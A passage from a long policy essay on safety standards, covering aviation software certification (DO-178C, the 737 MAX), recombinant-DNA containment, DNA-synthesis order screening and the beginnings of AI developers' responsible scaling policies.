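Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated that one test unit would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 units the wait would be 114 years, but tests of such expensive systems rarely use more than ten.

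They also examined two popular ways around the problem. One is to record how fast a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

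The other idea is to use backups, as engineers do with hardware. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computers vote on each answer. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing would probably not reveal this problem in a very reliable system. In one of their examples, the versions fail together more than 300 times as often as independence implies, and a century of testing would most likely not detect it.

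They concluded that industry had to either accept a much weaker reliability requirement or give up measuring whether software met it. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### What replaced measurement

The aviation industry gave up measuring and instead specified how to develop the software. In 1980 RTCA, a private US body that brings together industry and government, set up a committee on airborne software. It published DO-178 in 1982, and later committees revised it together with EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. Volunteers write the text on their employers' time, and RTCA sells it.

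A manufacturer first works out what would happen if a piece of software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
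| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: crew workload rises significantly, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. Developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

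One Level A objective, modified condition/decision coverage, gives a good idea of the detail. Take a simplified rule for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to press its weight onto the wheels. The software should raise them if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

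| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough, but they would miss a mistake in the code that handles the wheels.

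An inspector can check this objective by reading the test records, so it is fully a technical specification. But it specifies how thoroughly developers must test the code, and nobody has a formula for converting 71 completed objectives into a failure rate. The FAA accepts this kind of evidence because testing a complex system exhaustively is impossible or impractical.

DO-178C has less formal legal force than the boiler code that binds nuclear plants. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one, and says that a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) allows alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety. A company would have to prove that its alternative is equivalent to a standard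 whose effect on safety nobody has measured, so nearly everyone uses DO-178C.

### Does a good process make safe software?

Critics complain that DO-178C certifies the development process without establishing that the product is safe. Developers can meet every objective and still build software to flawed requirements. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, banked slightly into an expected crosswind. One side of the landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. As a result, the spoiler software treated the aircraft as still in flight. The spoilers and engine reversers deployed late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had met its requirements, so extra coverage tests, which check the code against those requirements, would not have helped.

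Defenders of the standard reply by citing its service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the computer scientist John Rushby's statement that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. That is an impressive record for a standard in use since the 1980s, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. The Warsaw crash doesn't count because the fault was in the requirements.

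There have also been close calls. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent brief false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and Australian investigators found that the flight computers' algorithm could not handle one pattern of these readings.

The 3/n calculation also applies to service experience. If an airliner type has flown 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the target. The real rate may well be lower, but pilots, backup systems and cautious design also prevent crashes, so DO-178 is not the only reason for the record. The record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence about any particular objective. Other industries have not found a better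 answer. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Required results for small aircraft

For small aircraft, the FAA has gone furthest in leaving technical detail to a private body. Part 23 of its regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The old version prescribed many design details, which made it expensive to certify new equipment and awkward to certify anything the rule-writers had not foreseen, such as an electric motor. Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013. The FAA issued it in December 2016, and it took effect in August 2017.

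Seats are an example of the change. Under the old rule, a manufacturer strapped a 170-pound dummy into a seat on a sled and stopped the sled at specified speeds and angles, with a peak deceleration of 26 g in one of the tests for front seats. The new performance-based rule requires an aircraft to protect its occupants in an emergency landing from injuries that would stop them getting out. The details of how to show compliance moved into standards from ASTM International, whose committee on small aircraft includes manufacturers and regulators.

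The ASTM standards are voluntary, and a company can propose its own method, but it needs the FAA's acceptance for whichever method it uses. In May 2018 the agency accepted a first batch of 63 methods based on ASTM standards, 17 of them with changes. When ASTM revises a standard, the FAA can accept the new version by publishing a notice, which is much quicker than writing a new regulation. ASTM also publishes a simplified safety assessment, in which engineers follow a flowchart and sort failures into much the same categories as those used for airliners.

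It is too early to tell whether the new rules have made flying safer. Most small aircraft in use are decades old and predate the rules, and pilots' mistakes cause most of the crashes. The arrangement also depends on having good tests to accept. ASTM's committee started with the old Part 23, which contained decades of tests like the one with the sled, but a committee writing similar standards for frontier AI would have no such collection of tests to start from.

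### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the checking that these standards require. Since the 1950s Congress has let it delegate the work to private individuals, including engineers on the manufacturer's payroll. They review drawings, witness tests and sign findings of compliance on the agency's behalf.

The FAA used to individually appoint the engineers who did certification work for it, and they dealt with it directly. Under a 2005 rule, it can instead authorise a whole company, which then selects and manages the engineers itself. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

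There is a reasonable case for delegation, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and replacing them would be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to replace them. Anyone who wants an AI regulator modelled on the FAA, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei does, will have to decide how much of this delegation to copy.

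Delegated certification is risky because the delegates work for an employer with a deadline to meet. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines mounted further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed it back down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta until it crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the same way on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

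The FAA's rules already forbade designs in which a single faulty part could cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing avoided that rule by giving the hazard a lower rating. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. The rules allow a system to rely on a single sensor if its failure is rated major. Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the other warnings that a broken sensor would set off, and the crews of both flights had to deal with several at once.

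In September 2020, after an investigation of about 18 months, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within four seconds, and it did not give the FAA the test result. It later gave MCAS much more power over the tail, and key FAA staff did not know how far the system had changed. The committee staff blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment by Boeing and the conflict of interest built into delegation. They also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

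After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the estimate.

Both the checking and the rules were at fault here, and the two problems need different remedies. The existing rules would have required a competent inspector who knew about the ten-second test to treat the failure as catastrophic and reject the single sensor. To that extent the rules were good enough, and the checking failed because Boeing employees had information that the people with authority lacked. But the rules were also weak, because they let manufacturers assume a quick response without testing ordinary crews in the full emergency. The House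 staff stressed that the FAA had found the aircraft compliant, which they took as proof that the regulatory system needed repair. DO-178 was not to blame, since the MCAS code worked as Boeing had specified.

Congress responded to both problems in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. To strengthen checking, the Act requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, penalises supervisors who put pressure on those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. To improve the standard, it requires the FAA to validate a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating certain critical decisions. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA accordingly tells manufacturers to consult pilots and human factors specialists on whether a crew will recognise a failure and react in time. The agency still considers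 it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error.

The law left delegation in place, and Boeing's problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that no design standard would have prevented. The next month an expert panel set up by the 2020 law reported that Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA had taken back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019. It returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025, with the two alternating weeks.

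### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. An engineer training a neural network supplies examples instead, and the network's behaviour is encoded in thousands or billions of numbers that nobody wrote down as requirements. The coverage objective also loses its value, because a network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition with very few decisions. A handful of tests can cover all of it and reveal almost nothing about what the network will do.

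SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need. The draft standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) reached public consultation on August 1, 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented that month gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's undated work programme still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

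The committee has therefore spent seven years on a fairly narrow problem. The first edition of its standard concentrates on networks that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze, so they do not learn in flight. Like DO-178C, the standard covers the development process.

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to go back to measuring results. In their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then has to show, by statistical sampling, that the true rate is no higher. A regulator would not need to see inside the model, and anyone could repeat the test. Levy and Perl want the acceptable failure rate to be decided through public deliberation rather than by engineers or developers.

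Their main example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with its failure rate limited to aviation's one in a billion per hour. The authority divides that allowance among hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly, applies many random disturbances to each one, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. Averaging the results over many images and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper bound on the whole system's failure rate.

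The example demonstrates the procedure but contains no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl say that a developer can work out the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it gives:

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The bell curve does not remove the difficulty, because a one in a billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, far beyond nearly all observed scores. The developer is still extending a trend, much as the bug-counters did. The method came within one percentage point of exact calculations on small networks of about 300 neurons. That is useful for a limit of one in 20, but the error could be ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

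Their proposal is more convincing on who should choose the limit than on how to verify it, but they idealise the aviation precedent for choosing one. They say aviation's limit came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment, but according to the FAA, it came from a rough estimate and an assumed 100 failures.

The method faces further obstacles with frontier AI. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit language models when the disturbance is a random typing error, and the formal guarantee doesn't hold without that fit. The method also covers only accidental disturbances, so, like the NRC's safety goals, it leaves out deliberate attacks.

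## Biosafety: laboratory containment and DNA-order screening

Unlike aircraft engineers, molecular biologists in the 1970s wrote safety rules for a kind of accident that had never happened. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining a piece of one organism's DNA to the DNA of another. Some worried that a bacterium altered in this way might escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease, but they had no way to estimate how likely that was.

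### From a moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not have in nature, and on inserting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

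About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how paused experiments with recombinant DNA could resume. Some opposed any restrictions because nobody had demonstrated a danger. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants that they could be sued if their work injured someone. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved nearly all of it the next morning.

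The statement's main principle was that containment should match each experiment's estimated risk. Physical containment meant equipment and buildings that keep microbes in. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

A committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed rules. NIH released them as the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. If a technician spilled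 ten millilitres of a dense culture, containing about 10 billion bacteria, at most about 100 could preserve the DNA.

The committee assigned experiments to levels largely by judging how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Random fragments of primate DNA needed the strictest physical or biological containment because they seemed the most likely to carry a virus that could infect people. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* needed only the lowest levels. This ranking was reasonable, but it was guesswork. Nobody could check whether an experiment belonged in a P3 laboratory, although an inspector could check whether the laboratory had the right airflow. Like aviation's assumption of 100 possible catastrophic failures, the ranking let people proceed before they had the data.

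### Who had to comply, and who checked

A university that took NIH money for recombinant-DNA research had to follow the guidelines or risk losing the money. Companies using their own money could ignore them, although many promised to comply. In the late 1970s Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost NIH grants as a result.

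Institutional biosafety committees, which the guidelines require research institutions to set up, do most of the checking. Each committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Researchers register their experiments with the committee, which reviews the proposed containment, the facilities and the staff's training. It reports serious accidents and violations to NIH. Most members are judging their own colleagues, a conflict of interest much like that of the Boeing engineers who certified Boeing's aircraft. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the committees' minutes.

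The four physical levels became the basis for today's biosafety levels, which US health agencies set out in a manual first published in 1984. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and scientists can handle them on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*, and requires restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious diseases such as tuberculosis when inhaled, and adds inward airflow and two sets of doors. Level 4 is for often fatal diseases with no good treatment or vaccine, and workers wear air-supplied suits or use sealed cabinets. The manual also covers synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that laboratories should handle DNA that can produce an infectious virus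 at the same level as the virus itself.

### The objection from Cambridge

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on them. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked why the neighbours had had no say. Biologists testified on both sides. Critics objected that scientists who wanted to do the research had met among themselves, decided how much risk the public should bear, and handed the rules to an agency that funded their work.

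In July 1976 the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 research in the city, which it later extended. The city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and an engineer. They spent more than 100 hours on the review and questioned scientists on both sides of the debate. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council enacted the recommendations the next month.

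Although the residents' technical conclusions were close to the scientists', their review meant that people who would bear the risk had accepted it through their own government. The ordinance also applied to everyone in Cambridge, including companies outside NIH's authority. It did not drive the research away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### How evidence loosened the rules

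In June 1977, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting DNA into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not make it cause epidemics. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria did not infect the mice. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most recombinant-DNA experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

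The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this evidence was weaker than NIH suggested, and that scientific and commercial competition helped loosen the rules. She had a point about the late 1970s, when most of the evidence concerned a single weak strain. The decision to loosen them looks better now, because laboratories have repeated such experiments many times and nobody has traced an epidemic to one. The committee could also correct the guidelines easily, by moving an experiment to a lower containment level without rewriting the rest.

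The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Containment rules are written for people who want to keep the microbe inside the laboratory. Once companies began selling DNA by mail order, safety rules also had to address customers who might want to release a microbe deliberately.

### The DNA companies write a protocol

DNA-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, and ship the finished molecule. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and ordinary commercial DNA. Virologists were not surprised, but the experiment showed policymakers that a person might obtain a virus without having a sample of it.

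Congress's early attempt to write a specification went badly. A 2004 law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Read literally, that definition could cover the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, so DNA companies feared they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

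In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long, and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but many suppliers did not screen orders consistently. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible regulation before any harm occurred. They worked with the FBI to decide how to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

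In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended making common standards for screening DNA orders mandatory and limiting federal funding to researchers who bought from compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update and wouldn't need a new regulatory system.

Companies then disagreed about how thorough a voluntary standard should be. A mostly German association drafted a code under which human experts would examine worrying matches. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a fixed list, with no human analysis. This was faster and cheaper but would have missed more. Critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. On November 19, 2009, those two companies and three others announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium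 (IGSC) and a Harmonized Screening Protocol that included human review.

Eight days later the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The final version, also voluntary, followed in October 2010. It was the first national screening guidance in the world, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Epstein and colleagues report that some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than the companies had already adopted.

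### How a supplier screens an order

A DNA supplier first confirms who the customer is, compares the name with government lists of prohibited buyers, and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. Under the 2010 guidance, the software flagged an order if the closest match came from a pathogen or toxin that the government already controlled. This "best match" rule avoids flagging genes that dangerous and harmless organisms share.

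A human expert then reviews each flagged order. The supplier may need to ask what the customer plans to do with the DNA and check that the customer's institution does that kind of work. If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

Human review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its experts would have to clear about 1,000 legitimate orders to find the malicious one. Because the price of DNA has fallen steadily and the cost of expert time has not, screening takes up a growing share of the cost of an order.

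The screening is also unreliable. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers under Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 filled them. Shipping the fragments was legal, and making a virus from them would still take considerable skill. But the test showed that a supplier's promise to screen was weak evidence that its screening worked.

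### From guidance to a condition of funding

In October 2023, HHS replaced the 2010 guidance with a version that covered RNA as well as DNA, sequences as short as 50 letters instead of 200, and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory. It also widened the definition of a "sequence of concern" to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it came from an unregulated organism. HHS conceded that a database of such sequences might not exist yet. Several commenters on the draft wanted the government to build one, while others worried that a public database would help attackers.

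In 2024, the White House introduced the funding condition that the advisory board had recommended in 2006. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had called for the condition, out of concern that AI would make biological weapons easier to build. The White House released the framework on April 29, 2024, according to the HHS preparedness office's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and revised it that September.

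Suppliers could declare that they complied. The order had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop specifications and ways to check conformity, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither agency had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The funding condition was due to take effect on April 26. On May 5 Trump signed a new order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required officials to revise or replace the framework with stronger enforcement. The replacement was due that August but came out 15 months late.

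Private bodies kept working on standards during the delay. ISO had published a standard for making synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* calls its screening requirements basic and says that gaps in existing standards and guidance lead to uneven practice. The ISO standard requires suppliers to have a screening system, but two inspectors could still disagree about whether a given system is good enough.

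The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit launched in 2024, maintains the Common Mechanism, free open-source screening software that any supplier can use. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that mandatory screening could entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. Free software addresses this worry about capture by reducing the cost for small companies, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free tools that do so.

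### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. But proteins with quite different sequences can sometimes do the same job, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that these alternatives could evade the software (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

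Researchers used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, produced more than 70,000 variants on a computer, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. The tools detected the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones. *Science*'s news staff reported that one tool missed more than three-quarters of them. After the tool makers updated their software, the tools detected an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

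The researchers made none of the proteins, so their results do not show how many would have been dangerous. The 97% figure covers only the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep their function, and those models can be wrong. An attacker would also need more than one protein to cause an epidemic. Still, the study found a weakness in software that suppliers were relying on.

Wittmann's group handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They found the problem in 2023, told the affected companies and US officials in confidence, and spent months helping to fix it. The companies shipped the fixes before the paper appeared, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes. The paper omits details that would help someone evade screening. IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code and decides which researchers may see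 them.

The process worked because a few people knew one another and wanted to cooperate. The same circle is still studying the problem. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from Microsoft, IBBIS, two DNA suppliers and firms that make screening software. They know the tools unusually well, but they are largely assessing products that they or their colleagues make or use.

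An update lets screening tools recognise a new set of disguised sequences, while *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of how closely it resembles known ones. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving to the more complicated ways in which pathogens cause disease. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, so function-based screening would need a scientific advance as well as better software.

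### Where the law stands

On November 5, 2026, the White House published the overdue replacement for the 2024 framework. The new policy will take full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

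NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and run test attacks on suppliers and their software. A benchtop DNA synthesizer must not run a job unless verified software has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

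| Text | What suppliers screen | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Gene orders, for controlled pathogens and toxins | Members' promise | The companies |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Double-stranded DNA, for controlled stretches of 200 letters | Voluntary | Nobody |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | DNA and RNA of 50 letters or more, including threats no law controls | Voluntary | Nobody |
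| White House framework, 2024 | Harmful genes from controlled organisms, with 50-letter screening from 2026 | Condition of federal funding | Suppliers attest for themselves |
| White House policy, 2026 | Every order of 50 letters or more | Condition of federal funding | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers |

No US federal law yet requires every supplier to screen orders. Older laws control some dangerous organisms and sequences, so a supplier that ships a controlled sequence to the wrong person can be liable whether or not it screened the order. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to privately funded buyers. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*,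 2026). Since 2022, California has required its state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards.

The European Union has no binding screening requirement in force either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The UK's guidance of October 2024 sets out much the same checks for suppliers and customers as the American guidance, but it is voluntary.

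### Suppliers outside the scheme

IGSC members held a majority of the world market in 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and they include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI. That majority is much less reassuring than it would be for most voluntary standards, because an attacker can choose the supplier. Even if 90% of the market screened perfectly, a determined buyer could look for a company in the other 10%.

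Jason Gammack, a DNA-synthesis executive, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers that screen orders may lose sales to those that don't, because screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, did not have this problem, because every US nuclear operator joined and the NRC could close a plant. The IGSC can exclude a member, but a company can keep selling DNA without belonging to it.

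The new US policy reduces the incentive to skip screening but does not remove it. A supplier with many university customers will probably screen all its customers, because running two systems is a nuisance. A supplier that sells only to private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. NIH's 1976 rules had the same private-sector gap, which the Cambridge ordinance closed within that city.

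Many of the companies affected now support a law, and so do AI developers. The developers' safety policies already set thresholds for how much help a model may give with biological weapons. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter alongside leaders of DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is sensible, since reliable screening would stop some attacks even if a model had already given dangerous advice. Supporting the rule is also easier for them because most of the cost falls on another industry.

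Even a law that covered every supplier would leave gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays Esvelt's concern that someone could divide a dangerous sequence into pieces below the 50-letter limit and order them from different companies, so that no single supplier would see the whole order. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

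### Keeping the standard current

Containment rules could loosen as evidence accumulated, because *E. coli* does not change its behaviour in response to them, whereas screening standards have had to tighten and can be studied by an attacker. The IGSC revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024, while the US government took 13 years to revise its guidance. Both would have been too slow to address the flaw that Wittmann's group found, which the software companies fixed in months.

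A law that rarely changes should impose the duty to screen, and a technical body that can make frequent updates should maintain the list of sequences and the tests. The new policy does part of this by assigning the list and the tests to NIST, while the White House reviews the policy at least every four years. The tests matter more than the list, because a supplier can have a current certificate while its software misses new designs.

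NTI reports that NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and a future president could withdraw the whole policy. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds.

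## Company safety frameworks

AI developers loosely modeled their first safety standards on the numbered biosafety levels that biology laboratories use for containment. On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the chatbots available at the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

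The template came from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic credited it with the idea, although ARC Evals published its own account of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy came out. Under such a policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop building or releasing more capable models until those protections improve. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate, calls these promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections.

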